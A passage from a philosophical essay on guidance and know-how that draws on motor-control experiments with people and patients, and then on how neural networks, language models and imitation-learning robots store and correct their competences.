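Kieran Setiya devised a case to test whether even simple movements require this knowledge. In Beddor and Pavese's version, a drug has paralysed a patient's hand, and his doctor tells him the drug will wear off at noon. The doctor is looking at the wrong charts but happens to be right. At noon the patient clenches his fist, as he had intended. Beddor and Pavese accept that he did not know beforehand that he would be able to clench it, but they point out that he can feel his fist clenching and so knows what he is doing while he does it.

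In Carter and Shepherd's version, the patient cannot feel his hand and is not looking at it. He believes, without good reason, that the paralysis has ended, and he tries to clench his fist and succeeds. Beddor and Pavese find it less clear that such an action would be intentional. Carter and Shepherd think that it clearly is, since people who have permanently lost the feeling in a hand can still clench it intentionally.

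Carter and Shepherd seem to be right, and the weaker condition about means does not help here. Clenching a fist is a basic action, which people do without doing anything else as a means to it. Pavese holds that each basic action is its own means, so the patient would have to know that he is clenching his fist as a means to clenching it. But he does not know that he is clenching it.

The patient has control, but he is not guiding his hand. If his fingers stopped halfway, he would not notice and could do nothing about it. So the case counts against Beddor and Pavese's theory of control, but it leaves open whether guidance requires some kind of knowledge.

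### What remains of the connection

Knowledge and intentional action can still be related even if Anscombe's principle is false. Piñeros Glasscock suggests that the will's function is to produce practical knowledge, just as perception's function is to produce knowledge of our surroundings. A traveller who looks at the one real barn among fakes sees it without knowing that it is a barn, and a person in a similarly unfavourable setting might act intentionally without knowing what they are doing. John Schwenkler likewise treats acting with knowledge as the standard case and thinks that exceptions need special circumstances.

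Beddor and Pavese object that a principle that holds only in normal circumstances can't explain why Fred did not enter the right code intentionally, because his circumstances were not normal. Shepherd and Carter doubt that the exceptions are so unusual. Besides Rick's shaving, they mention Beth, who tries to crack eggs without spilling any on the counter and often fails. Examples like these make it hard to treat intentional action without knowledge as rare.

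Davidson himself kept a weaker requirement, that people who act know what they are doing under at least one description. Piñeros Glasscock challenges even this with the case of a drug slowly paralysing a blindfolded volunteer's finger. Near the end she is still moving the finger but does not know it, because it would seem the same to her if it had stopped. For the same reason, however, she could not correct the movement if it went wrong. Davidson's requirement may therefore fail for intentional action but still hold for guidance.

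If guidance did require knowing what one is doing, it would not require much knowledge. Late in the day, Sisyphus may have no idea whether he is cleaning the floors, but he knows that he is moving a mop over them, and he can go back if he misses a patch. A nervous dancer can recover her balance while convinced that the performance is going badly. To guide what they are doing, agents have to register particular departures from their aim, but they need not know whether they will succeed. Even registering a departure may not amount to knowing about it, since people make some corrections without noticing them.

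## What experiments on human movement show about correction

In experiments, people reaching for a light that jumps sideways can correct their reach without noticing the jump, and they sometimes correct it even when they mean to stop. These findings are relevant to guidance because they show that correction can occur without the awareness or intention that usually accompanies it.

### Predicting and comparing

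When a person reaches for a cup, the brain sends a command to the arm muscles. On the usual account, it also uses a copy of that command to predict where the arm will go and how the movement will look and feel. Researchers call whatever makes this prediction a forward model. Feedback about the actual movement comes from vision and from proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. If the feedback differs from the prediction, the brain revises its estimate of where the arm is and adjusts the next command.

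Prediction is necessary because feedback arrives late. A hand moving at a metre a second travels 10 cm in a tenth of a second, so feedback that takes that long describes a place the hand has already left. The prediction can also be wrong, so the best estimate combines the two:

estimate = prediction + K × (feedback − prediction)

Here K is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the senses are more reliable. Suppose the forward model predicts that the hand has moved 20 cm, the feedback indicates 22 cm, and K is 0.25. The estimate is then 20.5 cm. In dim light K would be lower, and the estimate would stay closer to the prediction.

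### Leaving harmless errors alone

People who repeat an action reliably achieve their goal while moving slightly differently each time. This is hard to reconcile with many older models, which assumed that the brain first plans an exact path and then keeps the arm on it. Todorov and Jordan, in *A Minimal Intervention Principle for Coordinated Movement*, explain the pattern with a theory called optimal feedback control. Under this theory, the brain chooses at each moment the command that minimises the expected penalty for finishing the task from the present position, where the penalty includes both missing the goal and the effort used. The theory predicts that people correct a deviation only if it threatens the goal. *Task-dependent responses to muscle vibration during reaching* gives the example of someone steering a boat, who should correct for gusts of wind more vigorously in a narrow channel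 than on the open sea.

One of Todorov and Jordan's simulated tasks shows how this works. Two points start 20 cm apart and have to stop at the same place, which can be anywhere. In a simplified version, let e be the gap between the points near the end, and let u₁ and u₂ be the distances by which a last correction moves them. If r is the price of effort, the cost is

(e + u₁ − u₂)² + r(u₁² + u₂²)

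and it is lowest when u₁ = −e/(2 + r) and u₂ = e/(2 + r). If a disturbance pushes both points 3 cm to the right of where they were about to meet, e is still zero and the best correction is none. If it pushes only the first point, e is 3 cm. With r = 1, each point should then move 1 cm towards the other. That leaves a gap of 1 cm, because closing it would take more effort than it is worth. In Todorov and Jordan's full simulation, the points always stopped close together, but the place where they stopped varied a good deal.

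Correcting a harmless deviation takes effort, and it can introduce a new error because stronger commands to the muscles are less precise. A relaxed driver who lets her car wander within its lane may therefore be guiding it as well as anyone could.

The theory predicts that even very fast corrections will depend on what the person is trying to do, and they largely do. *Distributed task-specific processing of somatosensory feedback for voluntary motor control* describes experiments in which researchers suddenly pushed on people's arms. The muscles responded differently depending on the instructions, the target and any obstacles in the way, all in less than a tenth of a second. Nobody can think about a push that quickly, so the person's goal must have shaped the response in advance.

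The evidence for this theory has limits. *Sensorimotor feedback loops are selectively sensitive to reward* reports that the prospect of a reward strengthened some kinds of correction but not others, although the theory had treated them all alike. Varied movements are also weaker evidence for the theory than they seem. *Stochastic optimal open-loop control as a theory of force and impedance planning* shows that a model without feedback can produce the same pattern by tensing opposing muscles in advance, which makes the arm stiffer in some directions than in others. However, this stiffness only helps the arm resist pushes and can't redirect it to a target that has moved.

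### Targets that jump

When people reach for a light that appears to one side, they usually look at it about 200 milliseconds after it appears, and their hand starts moving 50 to 100 milliseconds after their eyes. Vision is poor while the eyes are moving. In 1986, Melvyn Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc used this to move the light slightly nearer or further away without anyone noticing, on randomly chosen trials. They also hid the participants' hands from view once the reach began, so that participants could not correct mistakes by watching their hands.

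*Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013) reviews the results. No participant could report that the target had jumped, yet their hands landed further along or further back by the distance it had moved. These reaches took about as long as ordinary ones and were just as smooth, with no sign of an added second movement. People's eyes normally land about 10 percent short of a target, so participants could not tell the error caused by the jump from a natural one. The same mechanism probably corrects small errors in everyday reaching.

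Later studies changed when the target jumped and how fast people moved. The table gives results from the review by Gaveau and colleagues.

| When the target jumped | Typical duration of the reach | How much of the jump people corrected |
|---|---|---|
| During the eye movement, to one side | 420 ms | About 90% |
| As the hand set off | About 450 ms | 88–100% |
| When the hand was moving fastest | About 450 ms | 20–40% |
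| During the eye movement, with very fast reaches | 210 ms | None |

People noticed the jumps in the second and third rows because their eyes had already reached the target. They still corrected smoothly when the jump came early enough, so these corrections don't depend on being unaware of the change. They don't depend on practice either, since people in another study in the review corrected for most of an unnoticed jump on the first trial.

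These times also help show whether a darts player can correct her throw. According to *Online updating of obstacle positions when intercepting a virtual target*, corrections begin about 100 milliseconds after a jump at the earliest. If the forward part of a throw takes much less than 200 milliseconds, the player is unlikely to be able to correct it, even automatically.

### Corrections that people tried to prevent

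Pisella et al. (2000) tested whether people could stop themselves from correcting a pointing movement. Six participants pointed quickly at a green dot on a touch screen. On 20 percent of trials, the dot jumped sideways by 3.5 degrees of visual angle just as the finger left the screen. The participants could see the jump, and the researchers had told them to stop moving at once if it happened. Another six did the same task but were told to follow the dot.

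People told to stop when the dot jumped still touched its new position on 9 percent of those trials, more often than their ordinary inaccuracy would explain. They knew that they had made a mistake and expressed "strong frustration". Nearly all of these mistakes came in movements that lasted between 200 and 300 milliseconds, whereas carelessness would have produced them at every speed. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, people who were trying to stop corrected as often as people who were trying to follow the dot. In slower movements, people increasingly managed to stop.

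Two other groups saw a green dot and a red dot, which sometimes swapped colours as the finger set off. The swap moved the green target exactly as far as before, but nobody made unwanted corrections. Those told to follow the green dot could do so only by slowing down. The fast system apparently responds to where a target is but can't identify which of two dots is now the target.

The experiment had only six participants, but three new participants later made unwanted corrections on about 10 percent of jumps. Day and Lyon, whose experiment Gaveau and colleagues also review, found a similar effect in 2000. They asked people to move in the opposite direction if the target jumped. The hand first moved towards the target, after about 125 milliseconds, and reversed only after about 200.

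Pisella et al. also tested I.G., a 29-year-old woman whose stroke had damaged both sides of her posterior parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain. She saw every jump and could say which way the dot had gone. She could stop as quickly as healthy people, and she never made an unwanted correction. But when she tried to follow the dot, she rarely managed the fast corrections that others made without effort. Unlike the healthy participants, she found stopping easier than following the dot, and she explained that this was because changing direction meant first working out where the dot had gone.

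In a preliminary test, a patient with damage to the frontal lobe showed the opposite pattern. She followed the dot every time it jumped, although throughout the experiment she could repeat the instruction to stop. Adjusting a movement and stopping it are both parts of guidance, but either can fail while the other still works.

### A line that bends

In the experiments by Goodale and Pisella, the target changed. In *Limited Conscious Monitoring of Motor Performance in Normal Subjects*, Fourneret and Jeannerod (1998) kept the goal the same and changed what people saw of their own movement. Thirteen participants drew lines straight ahead on a tablet. A mirror hid the hand and showed the line from a computer screen. On some trials, the computer tilted the line to the left or right by 2, 5, 7 or 10 degrees. A tilt of 10 degrees would move the end of a 20 cm line by about 3.5 cm.

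The participants made the line look straight by moving their hand the other way. When asked afterwards which way their hand had gone, they greatly underestimated how far it had deviated, and nine of the 13 misjudged the direction. They did no better in a second session, when they answered by redrawing the movement with their eyes closed. Fourneret and Jeannerod concluded that healthy people are not aware of the signals their own movements generate.

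That conclusion now looks too strong. In *Optimal confidence for unaware visuomotor deviations* (2021), Pereira, Skiba and colleagues asked 31 people to steer a cursor to a target with a joystick while lying in a brain scanner. Each movement took two seconds, and on 79 percent of trials the computer turned the cursor off course, by about 20 degrees on average. Participants then reported whether this had happened and rated their confidence in the answer from 1 to 5. They reported 67 percent of the deviations but also corrected for the ones they didn't report.

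Participants' confidence averaged 3.7 when they missed a deviation and 4.6 when they correctly reported that there had been none. The further the cursor had strayed on a trial, the less sure they were that nothing had happened. The cursor's largest error alone would have allowed them to detect only about 42 percent of deviations, but they noticed more, so they may have been using some sense of what the hand was doing. Pereira and colleagues conclude that people monitor their movements well even when they are unaware of a deviation.

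The participants were also cautious about saying yes, so they may have half noticed some of the deviations they didn't report. If so, failing to report a correction is poor evidence of being unaware of it. *Feeling of control of an action after supra and subliminal haptic distortions* provides similar evidence. Participants tapped a virtual surface that a robot sometimes made them feel slightly too late. They adapted to delays they did not detect, but felt less in control. Still, a vague sense that something is off is much less than knowing that one's hand is veering left.

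### Acting without seeing or feeling

The patient D.F. is the best-known example of someone who can use visual information she can't report. Carbon monoxide poisoning had damaged her brain and left her unable to recognise shapes. In 1991, Goodale, David Milner and colleagues reported testing her with a slot that they could turn to any angle. She could not say which way the slot was turned, and she did little better than chance when she held up a card to match it. But when she posted the card through the slot, she turned it to the correct angle as she reached.

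Goodale and Milner took this as evidence that vision for action and vision for conscious perception use partly separate pathways in the brain. Researchers still dispute how separate the pathways are. In 2012, Thomas Schenk found that D.F. no longer opened her hand to the right width for an object if she could not touch it at the end of her reach, so touch may have been making up for some of what she couldn't see. Her posting shows that a person can fit a movement to something she can't describe. But the slot stayed still while she reached for it, so the target-jump experiments are better evidence that people can correct a movement without awareness.

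Other patients have lost feedback from their own bodies. Ian Waterman, called IW in the research papers, lost touch and proprioception from the neck down at 19, after an infection. His muscles still worked, but at first he could not control them at all. He learned to move again by watching his limbs and planning each action. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that a head cold is enough to send him to bed, because he can't move when he can't think clearly.

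Miall, Afanasyeva and colleagues (2021), in *The role of somatosensation in automatic visuo-motor control*, compared him with KS, a woman born without any feeling in her body. Both drew shapes and wrote words, with and without repeating an audiobook aloud. Miall and colleagues found little sign that he could do even the simplest drawing automatically. But KS signed her name faster while repeating the book, which suggests she had automated her signature without ever feeling her hand.

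Bard et al. (1999), in *Deafferentation and pointing with visual double-step perturbations*, found that a patient without proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving) could correct her hand's movement when a target jumped, even when she couldn't see her hand. She must have relied on signals inside the brain, such as copies of the commands it had sent. *Internally driven control of reaching movements* (2006) tested a patient called GL in a similar way. The target jumped as her unseen hand set off, and on some trials the only cue to its direction was a beep. On average she corrected for 77 percent of the jump, about as much as healthy people did. But healthy people turned directly towards the new position, whereas she moved forwards, then sideways, then forwards again.

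This kind of correction is not enough to guide a movement against interference, which requires information about what actually happened. GL can compare a new target with where her hand should be, but if somebody held her wrist and she could not see it, her prediction would be wrong and she would have no way to tell. Setiya's patient, who clenches a fist he can't feel, is in the same position. *Understanding implicit sensorimotor adaptation as a process of proprioceptive re-alignment* notes that people without proprioception keep many well-practised movements but have marked difficulty controlling them by feedback.

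### When a correction belongs to the agent

Suppose two people in Pisella's experiment each make a movement lasting 220 milliseconds. The dot jumps, and both fingers follow it to the new position, but one person was trying to follow the dot and the other was trying to stop. As far as we can tell from the experiment, the same mechanism corrected both movements in the same way, but we can hardly say that the second person was guiding her finger to the dot. So we can't conclude that an agent is guiding a movement just because it corrects itself, even towards something she was recently aiming at. This is Frankfurt's contrast between guidance by a person and guidance by a mechanism, except that here the mechanism moves the whole arm and not just the pupils.

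Automatic corrections can count as an agent's guidance. If they never did, people would guide very little of what they do, and IW, who has to think about every movement, would guide his actions more fully than anyone else. In Goodale's experiment, the participants wanted to touch the light, and they succeeded because of corrections they did not notice. Shepherd's account of control allows for this, because it requires a reliable route from plan to behaviour, and that route can include processes the agent is unaware of.

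On this view, a low-level correction is part of the agent's guidance when it serves what she intends. The people who drew straight lines were guiding the line on the screen and, by doing so, guiding their hands. They did not know they were moving their hands to the left, so they did not do that intentionally, but it was part of how they intentionally drew a straight line. A person can guide what she does under one description and not under another, just as she can do something intentionally under one description and not under another.

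A correction that would have happened whatever the person intended may have served her intention only by coincidence. If a rider wants to go home and her horse always turns for home, she gets what she wants, but she is not guiding the horse unless she could have made it go elsewhere. In movements of 200 to 240 milliseconds, people who wanted to stop corrected just as often as those who wanted to follow, so their intentions about the jump made no difference to how often they corrected.

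But their intentions still made a difference. The finger moved towards the dot only because they had decided to point at it, and when they moved more slowly, they could stop. The experiments with sudden pushes also show that what people intend can shape some corrections before those corrections begin. A rider who can't stop her horse from taking one step towards home, but can turn it round on the next, is still guiding the horse. Similarly, the fast corrections in Pisella's experiment can be part of a reach that the agent guides, even though she couldn't have prevented the individual corrections.

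Corrections therefore serve an intention only if the agent's aim explains the direction they tend to take, and a different aim could redirect them, at least given enough time. The widening of pupils in the dark fails this test because it happens whatever the person is trying to do. The unwanted corrections also fail when judged against the intention to stop, though they are by-products of a system whose corrections usually pass. Pavese says something similar about skill. If a basketball player catches a ball by reflex when catching it ruins her plans, the catch still manifests her skill, but skill characteristically shows in actions the player controls.

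## How learned systems store what they can do

Brain damage can remove the ability to adjust a movement but leave the ability to stop it, or the reverse, so the two abilities presumably depend on partly different tissue. Abilities are harder to locate in a learned system because training adjusts the same parameters for everything the system does.

### Two weights and two competences

A very small network shows how this happens. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results:

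output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose we want it to output 3 when the inputs are (1, 1), and 1 when they are (1, −1). We start with both weights at zero and show it one example at a time. After each example, we change each weight by the error multiplied by that weight's input and a step size of 0.5.

- For (1, 1), the output is 0, which is 3 too low. Each weight goes up by 0.5 × 3 × 1, to 1.5.
- For (1, −1), the output is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which is 1 too low. The first weight goes up by 0.5, to 2, and the second goes down by 0.5, to 1.

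With weights of 2 and 1, the network gets both examples right, since 2 + 1 = 3 and 2 − 1 = 1. If we try to remove only one of these competences by setting the second weight to zero, both outputs become 2, and we lose both competences. Setting the first weight to zero instead gives 1 and −1, which are also both wrong. Neither competence has its own weight, so both are distributed competences, which depend on parameters that also serve other competences.

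But training made two changes to the weights, (1.5, 1.5) and then (0.5, −0.5), and we can undo either one. If we subtract (0.5, −0.5), the network still outputs 3 for (1, 1) but outputs 0 for (1, −1). So a competence can have its own share of every weight even if no weight is used for it alone. We can remove one competence here without affecting the other only because each change adds nothing to the output for the other's example. The output for (1, 0), which wasn't in the training data, depends on both changes, and is 2 when both are in place.

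Language models have millions or billions of weights arranged in layers, with steps between the layers that are more complicated than addition. Developers first train them to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, point out that text from the internet contains many tasks. For example, "TL;DR" often comes before a summary, and matching sentences in two languages serve as translation exercises. A model that predicts such text well can therefore summarise and translate, using the same weights for both. The text it receives determines its activations, which are the temporary values it computes, and these determine which ability it uses. Given a few worked examples in the prompt, a model can even do a new task without any change to its weights.

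### Whether a network could have separate beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of network with distributed storage, people have no beliefs. They thought it was too early to tell whether memory does work this way.

Ramsey and colleagues' argument relies on how we ordinarily explain what people do. Suppose Alice wants to send some emails and also wants to talk to her research assistant, and she believes she can do either at her office. If she goes there, we assume that only one of these desires may have led her to go, and that there is a fact about which one did. We treat beliefs in the same way, as separate states with their own content, each of which can cause behaviour or play no part in it. Ramsey and colleagues called these assumptions propositional modularity.

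To show what a network that doesn't store each piece of information separately would be like, Ramsey and colleagues trained one with 16 input units, four units in the middle and one output unit to judge whether 16 short sentences were true, such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have legs". It learned them all, and it correctly judged "Cats have legs" true and "Cats have scales" false, though neither was in its training set. Many of the same weights contributed to every answer, so Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have fur played a part in any particular answer. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from those of the first in many places, and no part of it held the extra sentence.

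Some critics suggested that a network's belief that dogs have fur might be its disposition to produce a certain pattern of activations when it receives the sentence "Dogs have fur." Ramsey and colleagues agreed that such a disposition lasts while the network is idle, just as a sugar cube is soluble when it is dry. But they replied that the disposition can't act as a separate cause, because the same weights underlie all the network's other dispositions.

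This reply is less of a threat to know-how than to belief. We credit a driver with both the ability to turn left and the ability to turn right without expecting them to be separate parts of her. Ryle likewise treated skills as dispositions rather than hidden causes. Even for beliefs, the argument may prove too much. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* compares the case with quantum physics, which does not vindicate our ordinary ideas about middle-sized objects but does not imply that there are no tables or chairs.

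Ramsey and colleagues also conceded that networks might store information in a hidden way, as computers can. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence and leave the others alone. Discovering something similar in networks would seriously undermine their argument, they said, but they thought it was up to their critics to show that it was likely. In the two-weight network, the shares (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5) are a hidden division of this kind. Experiments are needed to find out whether large networks have anything similar.

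### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Martin Davies, also writing in 1990, looked for a kind of knowledge that a system could have without storing explicit rules. It had to be more than behaving as if it followed a rule. A network that sorts cats from dogs might fit a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well, so its behaviour alone may not show which rule explains its answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, sets out Davies's three conditions for what he called tacit knowledge:

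- *Semantic description*: the system's inputs and outputs stand for something.
- *Causal systematicity*: where several inputs and outputs share a pattern of meaning, a single mechanism in the system accounts for all of them.
- *Syntactic structure*: those inputs share a property that makes the system process them with that mechanism.

A network that completes sentences about landmarks with "Paris" or "Berlin" may tacitly know where the Eiffel Tower is if one mechanism produces "Paris" for all the sentences about the tower. If it has memorised each sentence separately, it does not tacitly know this. We can tell the two cases apart by interfering with the network. Changing a shared mechanism should change the completion of every sentence about the tower, while changing one memorised sentence should affect only that sentence's completion.

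Davies denied that networks with distributed storage meet the condition about syntactic structure. A network's activations for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differ from those in "a cup of coffee", so there may be no single property that all inputs about coffee share. Budding replies that the condition is too strict. Language models turn words into long lists of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. She thinks this similarity is enough for a model to process related inputs in the same way.

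Similarity alone can't be enough, though. The Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are both famous landmarks in European capitals, so their lists are presumably similar too, yet the network has to give different answers for them. Most support for Budding's view therefore comes from experiments that interfere with a model.

She relies on a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They disrupted the activations of GPT-J, an early language model, until it got a fact wrong, then restored them piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. This pointed to certain middle layers. They then edited the weights in those layers so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The edits mostly carried over to rewordings of the same fact and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. After an edit that moved the tower to Berlin, the model mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate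 on the way there.

In 2023, however, Peter Hase and colleagues found that editing layers where a fact does not seem to be stored worked about as well. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored. Budding accepts this and calls the evidence preliminary. But Davies's conditions don't require a mechanism to be in one place. A mechanism spread over several layers could still account for all the answers about the tower, provided it is the same mechanism each time. The edits are imperfect evidence that it is the same, since some failed to carry over and some affected other facts.

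Budding leaves open whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the ordinary sense. Gareth Evans thought it differs from belief because people use it only for particular purposes, such as forming sentences, whereas they can use a belief for almost anything. By that standard, the model's remark about the Brandenburg Gate suggests a state a little more like a belief, because the edited fact affected an answer to a different question.

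### Instrumental knowledge

Yildirim and Paul say that a language model has "instrumental knowledge" if it can do tasks across a suitable range of subjects, regardless of what is inside it. They contrast this with worldly knowledge, which relies on a model of how things in the world are arranged and affect one another. For example, a person can work out from how objects move that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball.

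When Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 about this in 2023, it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they asked about a sphere and a cube instead, it answered incorrectly eight times out of ten. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how often such phrases occur together in text. Later models may well do better, but the example shows why success on one version of a question is weak evidence that a model can answer it in general.

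The notion of instrumental knowledge resembles ability accounts of know-how and has the same weakness. A model might succeed at a task for reasons that have little to do with what makes the answer right, just as Susie can annoy Joe without knowing how. Yildirim and Paul can accept this, since they say instrumental knowledge differs in kind from ordinary human knowledge. But then showing that a model has instrumental knowledge of a task doesn't establish whether it knows how to do the task in the sense that matters for people. Knowing how the model does the task helps to answer that.

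### Networks with most of their connections missing

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to stay at zero during training, to try to make the models' competences easier to separate. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was not zero. They then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of parts that could still do it when they froze all the others at their average values.

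These sets of parts, known as circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit and leaving everything else in place badly damaged performance on the task, so the circuit was necessary for the competence as well as sufficient for it.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later part of the network finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The competence is not completely separate, though. The main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so most of those connections do something else.

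Another circuit chose between one and two closing brackets at the end of a list, depending on whether the list was inside another list. It did this by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and correctly predicted that the model would then close a nested list with too few brackets. Very long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. Rather like Susie's way of annoying Joe, the circuit usually gives the right result but depends on something that only tends to go with what matters.

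These findings come from sparse models, which were built to be easy to take apart and need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability. Even in these models, Gao and colleagues found that concepts in harder tasks were spread over several parts that also had other functions. Their results show that competences can be fairly separate in a network, but not that they are in the networks people use.

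To begin answering that question, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one and learned to translate between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce a single mark where a double one belonged. The dense model therefore had a pattern of activations that controlled this behaviour, although perhaps no single unit did.

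### Taking ordinary networks apart

If dense models stored competences separately in the simplest way, single weights would have recognisable functions. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested this by setting one weight at a time to zero and recording where the model's predictions changed. A language model then briefly described those places, for example as text near verbs like "called" and "shouted".

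To test a description, the researchers restored the weight only where the description applied. To pass, this had to undo at least 75 percent of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else had to undo no more than 25 percent. They also rejected descriptions that applied to more than half of the text, since a description that covers everything would pass easily. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

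| Model | Same text used to write the description | Reliably, on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37% | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 13% | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on varied text | 12% | 0.4% |

In the dense models, most of the descriptions that seemed to work failed on new text. A weight might have a job too complicated for a short description, so the true figures could be higher. But hardly any weight in a dense model seems to have one simple job. This is what Ramsey and colleagues would have expected.

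The two-weight example suggests looking for shares of weights instead. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* for a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They divided its weights into pieces that add up to almost exactly the original weights, and trained the division so that the model would need as few pieces as possible for any given token. In the two-weight network, the inputs (1, 1) need only the piece (1.5, 1.5), and we could remove any amount of the other piece without changing the output.

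They also required that removing any combination of unneeded pieces should make no difference, because two pieces might cancel each other out, so that removing both would do no harm but removing either one alone would. Since they could not test every combination, they tested random ones and searched for the most damaging ones.

The division produced about 10,000 pieces that were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1 percent) at each position in a text. Many had recognisable roles. Some, for example, helped to detect the word "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Bushnaq and colleagues used what they had learned to rewrite by hand how the model predicted words for emotions.

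But the pieces the method marked as needed did not reproduce the model very well. The original had a prediction error of 2.71, and all the pieces together had an error of 2.72. With only the marked pieces at each position, the error rose to 2.94, about what the original had after 12 percent of its training. A thorough search could also find combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruined the output. Perhaps thousands of effects, each too small to matter alone, can add up.

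We can also divide the same weights in more than one way. We could split (2, 1) into (2, 0) and (0, 1), which adds up just as well but separates nothing useful. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, narrow the choice by tying each piece to the activations that it reads or writes. They report that they could use the pieces to edit Qwen-3-8B, which has over 100 times as many parameters as the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied.

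This evidence weakens the argument of Ramsey and colleagues without refuting it. They said that a distributed network has no parts that are active in some episodes and idle in others, but here most pieces are idle, or nearly so, at any given moment. However, a piece that helps detect a verb is not a belief, and the model needs about 200 such pieces to predict a single token. The pieces these methods have found look more like components of many competences than like separate beliefs or skills.

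### What distributed storage implies

A disposition need not be located in one part of the thing that has it. A glass is fragile because of how its molecules hold together throughout. The two-weight network is disposed to output 3 for (1, 1) whether or not anyone can find a share of its weights that explains this. If know-how is a disposition or an ability, distributed storage is no reason to deny that a learned system has it, or that the system is disposed to correct mistakes. To find out whether a system has that disposition, we have to see what it does when something goes wrong.

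Distributed storage raises more questions for intellectualism, the view that know-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. In *Knowing That as Knowing How*, Piccinini and Hetherington describe intellectualism as committed to representation, because knowing a fact requires being able to represent it. Anti-intellectualists can accept representations too, as Piccinini and Hetherington do. On their account, a state that represents something has a structure that matches it, carries information about it, can sometimes occur without it, and can guide action.

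Some networks seem to contain states of roughly this kind. Yildirim and Paul describe a network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Li's team could read the position of every disc from the network's activations, and altering those stored positions changed the predicted moves to match. But this state represents the board, whereas an intellectualist needs one that represents a *way of playing*. The signal for quotation marks has the same limitation. It represents which mark opened the quotation, and the rule that the closing mark should match exists only in how the weights use that signal.

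Pavese might say that the circuit for quotation marks is a practical representation, since it breaks a task into steps that the network can already perform. However, her model for practical representations is a computer program, which a machine reads and then carries out. The circuit carries out its steps without anything reading them. If carrying out a procedure counts as representing it, intellectualism could be true of this network, but it would differ little from the view that know-how is an ability. If representing a procedure requires something more, such as an instruction that the network could also use for another purpose, the circuit does not provide it.

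## How robots learn to recover from their own errors

A robot can do a task well while everything goes as expected and still be unable to guide its own actions. This is a particular risk when it is trained only by copying people, a method called imitation learning. Someone operates the robot through the task many times, and a network learns to predict the person's movements from what the robot's cameras and sensors recorded. The trained network, called a policy, determines what the robot does in each situation.

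Skilled people make few mistakes, so the recordings contain few examples of correcting them. Suppose an expert always drives down the middle of the lane. The policy learns to steer straight from there, but if a small error takes the car half a metre to the left, the camera shows a view unlike any in the recordings. The policy might then steer further left, making the next view even less like the recordings. The driver in the earlier example of the drifting car removed part of her deviation each second, but this policy has no examples of such corrections.

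### How small errors add up

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the cost of such errors can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step costs 1, and the policy departs from what the expert would do with probability ε at each step, as long as it is in situations the expert would also be in. In the worst case, it never recovers from its first mistake. A mistake at the first step then spoils all T steps, a mistake at the second spoils T − 1, and so on. The expected cost is therefore at most

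ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

The published limit on the added loss is the simpler εT². With an error rate ε of 0.001 and a task of T = 100 steps, the limit is 10, so a policy that copies the expert correctly 99.9 percent of the time could lose the equivalent of a tenth of the task on average.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. In its simplest form, it works like this:

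1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy do the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the data, retrain the policy on all of it, and repeat from step 2.

If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations its own behaviour leads to, the added cost is at most uεT, where u is the most a single mistake can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the limit in the example falls from 10 to 0.1. DAgger's guarantee is slightly weaker because it includes an extra constant. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u may be as high as 100, which brings the limit back to 10, so practising on mistakes helps only when the robot can recover from them.

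The comparison between 10 and 0.1 also assumes the same error rate in both cases. This assumption favors DAgger, because a learner gets into more varied situations than an expert does, and acting correctly in all of them may be harder.

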